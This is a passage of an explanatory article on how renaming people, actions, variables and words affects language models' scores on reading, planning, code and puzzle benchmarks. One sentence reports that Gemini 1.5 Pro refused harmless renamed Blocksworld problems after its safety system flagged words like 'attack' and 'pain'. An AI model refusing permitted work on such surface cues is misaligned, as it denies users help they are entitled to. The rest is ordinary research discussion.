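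*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study of hostile politeness, found a larger effect. It used scenes from the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace* to test whether models can tell what a speaker really means and how each listener takes it. On 508 items, replacing the names consistently lowered Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy from 67.9% to 58.2%, averaged over two sets of new names. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 36.2% to 32.5%.

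Some of this loss could again come from missing background. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within a few days. The remark is an insult because everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival. A model that recognises the drama may know this too.

Kang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on expert interpretations of the drama. It scored 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones. Apparently it did not learn to depend on the names, though it easily could have, since its training material had the same cast.

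### Invented people, places and dates

Factual questions allow a cleaner test if researchers supply a document that contains everything needed to answer them. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. Other researchers had already used this method for arithmetic problems.

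Replacement numbers had to add up: if a text reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures also had to match. Events had to stay in the same order, and lifespans had to be realistic, so a historical figure could not live to be 800. The team checked that the invented names did not already exist, and sometimes softened descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify a real person even with the name changed.

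One fictitious passage describes the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the founding of its current system of government in 1949. The question asks how many years passed between the two, so the right answer is 11. The passage closely follows the history of France, where the corresponding dates are 1944 and 1958. A model that recognised France and answered from memory would give 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave 9.

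Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models on questions of this kind, which require reasoning and whose answers change with the document. All nine did worse on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on a single type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that need inference rather than calculation. The drops were smaller, from 1.3 to 5.3 points, over the whole benchmark, which also includes simple look-ups, questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the document can't answer.

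Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores, 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. This drop of 3.4 points means it made 1.78 times as many errors on the fictitious documents. More reasoning did not remove the difference. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 at the two higher ones.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to measure how much a model's stored knowledge contributes to its score:

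$$\text{contribution of stored knowledge} = P_R - P_S,$$

where $P_R$ is performance with real names and $P_S$ is performance with invented ones. Its renaming preserves links between names, so that a renamed Vancouver is still a city named after a person. But the subtraction only isolates stored knowledge if invented names are as easy to read and keep track of as real ones. A name such as "Tarvien Molquesp", from the Velanthor passage, may be an auxiliary demand.

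On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same after the names are replaced, only three of the nine models had a statistically clear drop, and some scored slightly higher. These questions use the same fictitious documents as the questions whose answers change, so scores should have fallen just as much on both if strange names were the whole problem. The result counts against that explanation, though not decisively, because the questions differ and a model that recognises the topic can still recall the right answer.

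Tighidet and colleagues also measured the effects of names and numbers separately, using 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. New names alone lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while new numbers and dates alone had no clear effect. For Qwen3.5-35B, only new numbers and dates had a clear effect, lowering its score by 4.5 points. A test that replaced only names would have missed most of Qwen's sensitivity to these changes.

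On the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the answer for the real document, such as 14 for Velanthor. Matches should have been common if models had skipped the document they were given and recalled the fact, so copying remembered answers is a poor explanation for most of the drop.

Memory could still interfere in ways that this count misses. For example, a model that took 1944 from memory and 1949 from the document would answer 5, which is neither the right answer nor the remembered one. Familiarity with a topic may also make a text easier to follow without supplying any answer. If repeated exposure to the names helped, replacing them should reduce accuracy more in documents whose names are more common. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of the small OLMo model, Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often the names occurred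 in its training data and how much accuracy fell.

### Facts that contradict what the model knows

An invented name removes any help from memory, because a model that reads the capital of Velanthor in a document has no other capital to recall. A false fact about a real name makes memory a source of wrong answers. If a table gives the capital of France as Lima, the model has to answer "Lima" although it has memorised "Paris". This difference resembles the one between meaningless and flipped labels, and it also arises in fiction. *WHODUNIT* (2025), a benchmark of detective stories, includes versions that give the suspects the names of Harry Potter characters or Hollywood celebrities. What a model associates with those names could affect which suspect it picks.

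Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested the effect of false facts using a football database. They kept its structure but changed facts about countries, clubs and players, including capitals, stadiums, citizenship and dates of birth. The prompt told models to use only the tables, so answering from general knowledge counted as an error, even if the answer was true in the real world.

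The study has 214 pairs of questions at three levels. At level 1, the model has to find one row in one table. At level 2, it has to connect tables, for example to get from a player to the player's country. At level 3, it also has to work out which rows matter, by ordering transfers by date, counting or comparing. The table shows accuracy with the real and the altered facts for five of the ten models.

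| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's gap was 0 points at level 1, 10.1 at level 2 and 18.9 at level 3. It could evidently read and report an altered value, but had more trouble using such values in longer reasoning. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as reasoning gets harder. But none of the other nine models had a gap that grew at both steps, and for most of the better ones it was largest at level 2. The weaker models got so many level 3 questions wrong with the real facts that they had less accuracy to lose. The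 numbers are also small, since the 18.9-point gap is a difference of 14 questions out of 74.

Wang and Liu read some of the models' explanations and found many that appealed to real-world knowledge instead of the table. This is direct evidence of interference in those cases, but it does not show how much of the gap interference explains. They did not test what the models knew without the tables and have not yet systematically checked whether the wrong answers match the original facts. GPT-4o graded each answer together with its explanation, so a correct answer could lose credit if the model justified it with a real-world fact.

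Tighidet and colleagues made that check for a similar conflict. They kept the real names in their documents and changed only the numbers and dates, so a model could still recognise the topic and recall the original values. In the four models they tested this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the original fact. The rate might be higher for Wang and Liu's tables, because a country's capital is easier to recall than a date in an encyclopedia article.

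Mixing real and invented details lowered scores only slightly more than inventing every detail. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the details in each document, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.7% to a low of 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% with all of them replaced. Five of the six other models tested this way also recovered by less than one point. Most of the loss in these documents therefore remained even when the text had no real details left to contradict the invented ones.

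## Renaming actions and objects in planning problems

Changing Ross's name in a scene from *Friends* hides facts about the series that the question depends on. Planning problems don't have this difficulty because each one states everything needed to solve it: the objects, the starting position, the goal and the rules for every action. The solver has to find a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

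### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is the standard example. In one problem, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. A hand can move one block at a time, using four actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

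| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three preconditions |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The precondition |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
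| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear | All three preconditions |

A version called Mystery Blocksworld renames the four actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". A clear block becomes a "province", a block on the table a "planet", an empty hand "harmony", and holding a block "pain". A block that is on another block "craves" it. The problem and both plans below come from the prompts that Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) used in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*.

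| Step | Original plan | Renamed plan | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C | A is on C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B | The hand holds B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A | B is on A, which is on C |

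A plan that starts with "pick up A" breaks the rules because C is on top of A. In the renamed problem, the same rule forbids starting with "attack A", because A is not yet a "province".

The match holds for any plan. Let $s$ be the set of facts that are true at some moment. If an action $a$ has all its preconditions in $s$, performing it gives the new set

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

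where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ those it makes true. If a renaming $r$ gives every name its own replacement, then

$$r(s') = (r(s) \setminus r(\text{del}(a))) \cup r(\text{add}(a)).$$

The two versions therefore remain equivalent after every action, so a renamed plan reaches its goal if and only if the original does. The blocks could also have new names.

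A classical planning program searches for a plan using only the pattern of preconditions and effects, so replacing "clear" with "province" in the rules makes no difference. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), one such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems. It took 0.265 seconds on average, whether the names were ordinary, misleading or random.

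Planning provides the cleanest renaming test because the renamed problem contains all the information in the original, and a program can check any plan step by step without an answer key. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) proposes using renaming alongside ordinary planning tests rather than replacing them.

The proof concerns the problem, though, and not the reader, for whom strange names may still be an auxiliary demand.

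### Mystery Blocksworld, 2022 to 2024

The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular kind of problem. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University later applied the idea to language models in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that includes Mystery Blocksworld.

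In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example, it solved 210 with ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none with random strings. With a worked example, it still solved only 26 with the misleading names and 12 with random strings. The researchers concluded that any success the models had was probably due to "pattern matching rather than reasoning", since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

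They also used a program to check GPT-4's plans and give it feedback on the errors, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had first got wrong, but only five of 50 renamed ones. In the 2024 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a dictionary that explained, for example, that "attack" means picking up a block from the table. It still solved only 10%. Using the dictionary adds a step, because the model has to translate its plan back into the strange words. But these two results make it hard to argue that GPT-4 could plan well and merely didn't know what the words meant.

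There was no human comparison for the renamed problems. Fifty people each tried one ordinary problem, and 39 found a valid plan. The misleading words caused at least one failure unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer after its safety system flagged the renamed problems as possibly dangerous content, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

By September 2024, no ordinary language model in the group's tests had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Llama 3.1 405B, the best on the ordinary version at 62.6%, solved at most 3.5% of the Mystery problems. OpenAI then released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. With random strings, it also wrongly classified 11.5% of solvable problems as impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues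 still held that earlier models retrieve approximate answers, but described o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

### Eight kinds of problem

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight kinds of problem, or domains, from the 2023 planning competition. They generated 45 new problems for each domain so that models could not have seen the solutions. The problems involve up to 477 blocks, and some problems need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The 2026 version covers models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

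Each model had one attempt per problem and no software to help it, and a program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings. The table gives the number of problems solved before and after the change. The last column gives the results for Scorpion Maidu, the best of three planning programs. Its results don't depend on the names.

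| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 29 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 | 21 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked places | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 | 22 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 | 33 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches despite allergies | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 | 23 |
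| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 45 |
| Rovers: collect samples on a planet | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 | 31 |
| Spanner: gather spanners and tighten nuts | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 | 30 |
| **All 360 problems** | **245 → 231** | **205 → 152** | **157 → 93** | **234** |

When actions and objects had random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved almost as many problems as the best planning program. It lost 5.7% of its original score, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 40.8% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, solved 20 problems with the original names and none with random names.

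Models that scored higher on the original problems did not always lose less after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer of the original problems than GPT-5, but its score fell by only 11.8%, from 161 to 142.

Some scores rose with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more problems in Transport, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 41 out of 45 in Spanner. With a single attempt per problem, a difference of four could easily be chance, although a difference of ten is less likely to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses could also be chance, as several are only one problem.

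La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, also tested newer models on PlanBench. Without using a planning program, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld, so at least one fast, inexpensive model can now solve nearly all of its problems. On a delivery task, the model scored 96.8% with ordinary names and 97.5% with misleading ones.

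GPT-5.4 did far worse in the same study. It scored 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, and its score on the delivery task fell from 49.3% to 7.3% when the names were misleading. These figures are hard to trust as a measure of its ability, because GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over the four PlanBench tasks, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6%. Something about the set-up may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, a method that can reject valid plans that differ from the reference.

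### Recognising the problem behind the names

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often re-identified the domain from its structure alone. For instance, it recognised Sokoban from the grid and the pushing of boxes, though the problem no longer contained any words for them. Corrêa and colleagues found that this happened consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, the first four domains in the table, and never for the other four.

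Gemini solved 104 ordinary problems in the four domains it recognised, and seven fewer overall after renaming. In the four it did not recognise, it solved 141 ordinary problems and also seven fewer after renaming. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in the unrecognised domains. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of familiar domains can't account for the whole result.

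Recognition may still have helped Gemini, despite the similar losses. GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24% respectively. The recognised domains may be harder to solve without meaningful names, so recognition could have reduced Gemini's loss there. The study doesn't report checking the other two models' reasoning for signs of recognition, so they may have recognised some domains too. A model can also recognise a problem without writing that it has.

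A model that recognises Blocksworld can at most recall a method for solving a new problem, not the plan itself. Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from the bottom, a well-known method that works for any Blocksworld problem. It still had to work out which blocks to move and in what order, sometimes over hundreds of steps. This is far from verbatim memorisation, although a model that knows the method has less to work out than it would with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

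Recognising a familiar problem can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained for planning that scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new description and write the original actions, such as picking up and stacking, which were no longer available. On a generous reading, it had linked the renamed problem to the familiar one but failed to translate its answer into the new names.

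In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) changed the setting of Blocksworld as well as the words, rewriting it as a puzzle about a network of linked points. The table became a "root node" and the hand a "transfer node". In the blocks version of one series of problems, Gemini 3 Pro built towers from more than 100 scattered blocks. In the network version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently beyond 150.

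Bohnet and colleagues take the model's success as evidence of reasoning about structure, and suggest that it failed earlier partly because the network version is an unusual way to present the task. But terms such as "leaf", "attach" and "detach" also have helpful meanings. The experiment replaced one informative vocabulary with another, so it tests the effect of unfamiliar presentation more than the effect of missing names.

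### Which new names, and how many

A study that uses a single renaming can give a misleading result. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on four-block puzzles under 20 sets of new names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and between 5% and 65% with the new ones, depending on the set.

| New names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
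| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

The random strings in the first row reduced performance the least because QwQ identified the problem as Blocksworld in its reasoning and translated the strings directly. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld. They did not see it identify the problem under the other names.

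They argue that the worst names form a coherent story, such as gardening or a trial, which the model struggles to set aside. Cooking is an exception, at 27%. The names "release, grasp, separate, combine" are particularly hard because "release" now means picking a block up and "grasp" means putting it down. This resembles the flipped labels in worked examples, where a word's old meaning conflicts with its new one.

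Misleading meanings can't be the whole explanation, because "flixate" and "grample" have no meaning and the model still solved only 29%. Losing the helpful names was enough to lower the score. Someone who tested QwQ only with gardening words would have concluded that it could hardly plan, while someone who used only the random strings would have found it fairly robust and missed that it had recognised the puzzle.

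The number of changed names matters too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested the same 40 Blocksworld problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names for actions and facts replaced by meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, produced valid plans for 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. The rise from 37.5% to 40.0% is a difference of one problem.

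The model attempted a plan every time, but wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. Their design supports this, since only the vocabulary of the problems changed. However, the checker also rejected any action whose name was not in the renamed list, so some of the extra failures could be mistakes in copying meaningless tokens. The design therefore doesn't show that the model reasoned worse.

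The same study shows why the problems have to be the same under both sets of names. On two separately generated samples of 40 problems each, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with new ones. Taken alone, that result would suggest that renaming makes no difference or even helps. On the same samples, the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B solved 40% with ordinary names and none with new ones.

### The extra reasoning

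Models that can still solve planning problems after renaming usually do so by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 with misleading names and 111 with random strings. QwQ wrote about 3,600 tokens on average with ordinary names and 16,200 with misleading ones such as "attack" and "feast". It wrote only about 2,000 when it identified the random-string version as Blocksworld.

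Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so running out of tokens may explain part of its small drop in score. QwQ's successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, close to its limit of 24,576, so a higher limit might have raised its score. A tight limit exaggerates a model's dependence on names, which a generous limit can hide.

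*ALBI* (2026) gives a clear example of final scores hiding the help that models get from meaningful names. It uses a task related to planning, finding logical rules that fit a set of examples. The system tests each rule that a language model proposes and lets the model revise it. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro solved every task with and without meaningful names, but removing the names raised the average number of rounds from 1.7 to 2.6 for Gemini, from 1.5 to 2.5 for Claude and from 1.4 to 1.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With only one round, all three would probably have scored lower without the names.

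Bohnet and colleagues also found that when Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan. This is some evidence that it followed the moves one by one, because looking up a finished plan would not obviously require the same amount of reasoning for every step.

Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ's internal state at the words for each action while it reasoned, and compared these states across the different sets of names. "Attack", "plant" and "prosecute" all mean "pick up" in their versions of the puzzle. The states for these three words had little in common at first, but became more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the model's reasoning. The model seemed to be replacing the words' usual meanings with the role that the rules gave them.

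The researchers tested whether the model used these new meanings by averaging the later states across all the sets of names and inserting them early in its reasoning on other puzzles. With the misleading names of Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy rose by as much as 11 points at the best layer of the network. The evidence is modest, because the average gain over all the names was only 1.4 to 1.8 points in the clearest cases and the researchers tried several layers.

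Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model from which QwQ was made, solved no Mystery Blocksworld puzzles on its own. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues had it read QwQ's reasoning, its internal states changed much as QwQ's did, though a little more slowly. The ability to give familiar words new roles apparently predates the reasoning training. They suggest that the training mattered because QwQ now writes enough text to use that ability.

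## Renaming variables in code and words in puzzles

A computer program, like a planning problem, works the same way after someone replaces all its names. These three Python functions do the same thing:

```python
def add_prices(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total

def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        b = b + c
    return b

def find_highest(scores):
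    highest = 0
    for score in scores:
        highest = highest + score
    return highest
```

Given the numbers 4, 7 and 2, each function starts from 0, adds the numbers one at a time to get 4, 11 and 13, and returns 13. Python uses a variable's name only to find the value stored under it, so any other name would work, as long as the replacements are consistent and don't clash with one another or with Python's own names.

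But names matter to a person reading the program. The first function evidently totals prices, perhaps for a bill, while the second could total anything. The third looks like a search for the highest score, and a reader who trusts its names will expect 7 instead of 13.

### What a program is for and what it outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave language models two tasks. In one, a model reads a program and describes its purpose. Names are evidence of that purpose. Even a perfect reader could tell only that the second function above adds up a list, not that the numbers are prices. In the other task, a model predicts a program's output for a given input. Names don't affect the right answer, so if they help a model, they are surface cues.

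The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes, which are bundles of related functions, with descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. Variable names are typically about eight characters long in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench. The table gives scores out of 100 for describing a program's purpose before and after renaming.

| Model | ClassEval classes | Contest solutions |
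|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

GPT-4o graded all the descriptions, including its own. It recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact. After renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Someone who knows Minesweeper might have recognised it from the way the program counts neighbouring squares, so GPT-4o missed a clue that was still in the code. But in many other programs only the names reveal the purpose, so a lower score after renaming reflects missing information.

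Renaming variables lowers models' performance less on contest solutions, because the steps often show what the code does. One solution compares the letters at matching positions from the two ends of a word and changes both to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The models could tell, with or without the original variable names, that this makes a palindrome, a word that reads the same backwards.

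Renaming also lowered accuracy at predicting a program's output. In a first experiment by Le and colleagues, who do not name the model, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest solutions. The renamed programs still contain everything that determines the output, so missing information can't explain these drops.

A more detailed experiment used 37 programs from ClassEval and 96 contest solutions, chosen because they have many branches. Each of the four models tried every program five times, with four kinds of new names. With the original names, the models scored an average of 85.1% on ClassEval and 90.4% on the contest solutions. The table shows the average number of points they lost with the new names.

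| New names | Example | ClassEval | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain placeholders | `var1`, `method1` | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Look-alike characters | names that are hard to tell apart by eye | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Words from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading names | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Look-alike names, which carry no meaning, did the most harm on both benchmarks, while misleading names did the least on contest solutions. If the models had been relying on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm. A model that mixes up two variables because their names are nearly identical has made a reading error. Telling such names apart is an auxiliary demand of the test, so failing at it is weak evidence about whether the model can follow a program.

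The ClassEval drops are also small given the number of programs. Each of the 37 programs accounts for 2.7 points, so three of the four average drops are equivalent to each model failing between about two thirds of a program and one and a half programs more.

### Remembered outputs

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models recall outputs they had seen in training. To check, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program so that the correct output changed. A model that still gave the old output had probably remembered it. The researchers left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old output by chance.

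GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 contest solutions with the original names, five with look-alike names and two with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so for nine, five and three, respectively. DeepSeek V3 never did so on contest solutions. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are good evidence that names can trigger recall.

It is much weaker evidence that recall had raised their scores. Misleading names stopped nearly all of GPT-4o's remembered outputs, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. It could apparently work out most of those answers without recalling them. Le and colleagues' conclusion that existing benchmarks overestimate reasoning may still be right for some models, but GPT-4o's results on contest solutions don't support it very well.

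All four models are dated, and none is a reasoning model. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard for problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% in October 2026. GPT-4o's drops are therefore a poor guide to how much renaming would lower the newest models' scores. The leaderboard doesn't show that these models are immune to renaming, though, because writing a program is a different task from predicting what a renamed one will output.

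### People reading renamed code

Programmers also find code harder to read without good names. In a controlled experiment, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found that people located defects faster when names were full words rather than abbreviations or single letters. The slower searches do not show that the programmers did not understand code.

Short names can be informative too. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues collected variable names from 1,000 popular projects in five programming languages. The letter `i` is very common in loops, and programmers use several other single letters widely. Replacing `i` with `var3` removes a small hint that the variable is a counter. This may partly explain why renaming affected contest solutions, even though their variable names seemed to carry little information.

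The comparison with people is limited because Hofmeister and colleagues measured how quickly people found defects, while the models' scores measure how accurately they predicted outputs. Le and colleagues did not give their renamed programs to programmers, so it is hard to say how much of the models' loss in accuracy a careful human reader would share.

### Disguising famous logic grids

Logic puzzles allow a similar test. In the "Einstein" puzzle, five people of different nationalities live in a row of houses. Each house has its own colour, and each person has a different drink, pet and brand of cigar. The solver fills in a grid of 25 cells using clues such as "The Brit lives in a Red house." As in a planning problem, the solution depends only on how the clues connect the items, so replacing the drinks with hobbies would not change any of the steps.

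The Einstein puzzle, the similar "Zebra" puzzle and their solutions are all over the internet. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) presents a benchmark called Mystery-Zebra, which contains 19 altered versions of each puzzle. One version only makes the wording of the clues uniform. Others replace one to five categories, or keep the categories and replace the items, for example changing yellow to azure. The score is the share of correct cells, and filling in each row at random would score 20%.

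GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories changed, and were close to 20% both when all five had changed and when the categories stayed the same but the items were new. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still did well with two categories replaced, but beyond that its scores fell and became erratic.

The high scores on the original puzzle are hard to explain without memory. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) generated new puzzles of this type in several sizes and themes. They found that two-by-three grids were already suitably difficult for GPT-4o mini, and four-by-five grids for o3-mini, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o mini would therefore be unlikely to solve a five-by-five grid by deduction.

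R1's mistakes also suggest that it was not deducing the answer. When only some categories had changed, all its errors were in the changed rows. The clues link the rows, so a solver who deduced the answer would be unlikely to make errors only there.

The models probably remembered the solution rather than the exact text. Most models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed put the clues into uniform wording, even though this should have disrupted verbatim recall. Beyer and Reed suggest that passive sentences in the original, such as "Coffee is drunk in the green house", had made it harder to read.

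Beyer and Reed did not test people on the disguised puzzles, some of which read oddly, but they did generate 4,250 new puzzles using the same stock phrases. The open models scored about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size, on which the best open model, Llama 3.3-70B, got 34% of the cells right. The disguise therefore seems to have made a famous puzzle about as hard as an unfamiliar one, as we would expect if it only blocked recall.

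An ambiguity in the clues may have mattered more after the disguise. The GPT models often read "to the left of" as "somewhere to the left of", which Beyer and Reed count as an error, although ordinary English allows both readings. A model has to choose between them if it deduces the solution to the Einstein puzzle, but not if it remembers it.

### Respelling a language

In a linguistics olympiad, school students receive words or sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and work out its rules. A model may already know the language. GPT-5 can translate from Welsh, for example, so a puzzle about Welsh would not test whether it can work out the rules.

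*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. It also removes the languages' names and most clues to where people speak them. Each problem has up to six respelled versions, and the benchmark contains 6,995 question parts, including the originals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct answer exactly.

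Random respelling would ruin many problems. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. It is *-sız* after a or ı, *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, and *-süz* after ö or ü.

The Turkish word *ev* means "house", and *evsiz* means "homeless". If e becomes o and i becomes u, these turn into *ov* and *ovsuz*. The rule still holds, because the vowel in the ending belongs to the same pair as the last vowel of the word. If e became o but i became a, the result would be *ovsaz*, and the pattern would be much harder to see. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each problem about which letters could change places. They also kept borrowed words that might help a solver get started.

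Among the 15 model variants tested, the best scored about 59% on the original problems, and GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, at 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on respelled problems when it could reason first and 30% when it could not. GPT-5 scored 81% on the easiest respelled problems but only 31% on the hardest, so spelling was far from its only difficulty.

Several checks suggest that the models had been using their knowledge of the languages:

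- When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to work out the answers, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. It translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without any examples.
- The drops tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, although this was statistically clear only for the two hardest levels. Averaged over the respelled versions, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 on the Italian one.
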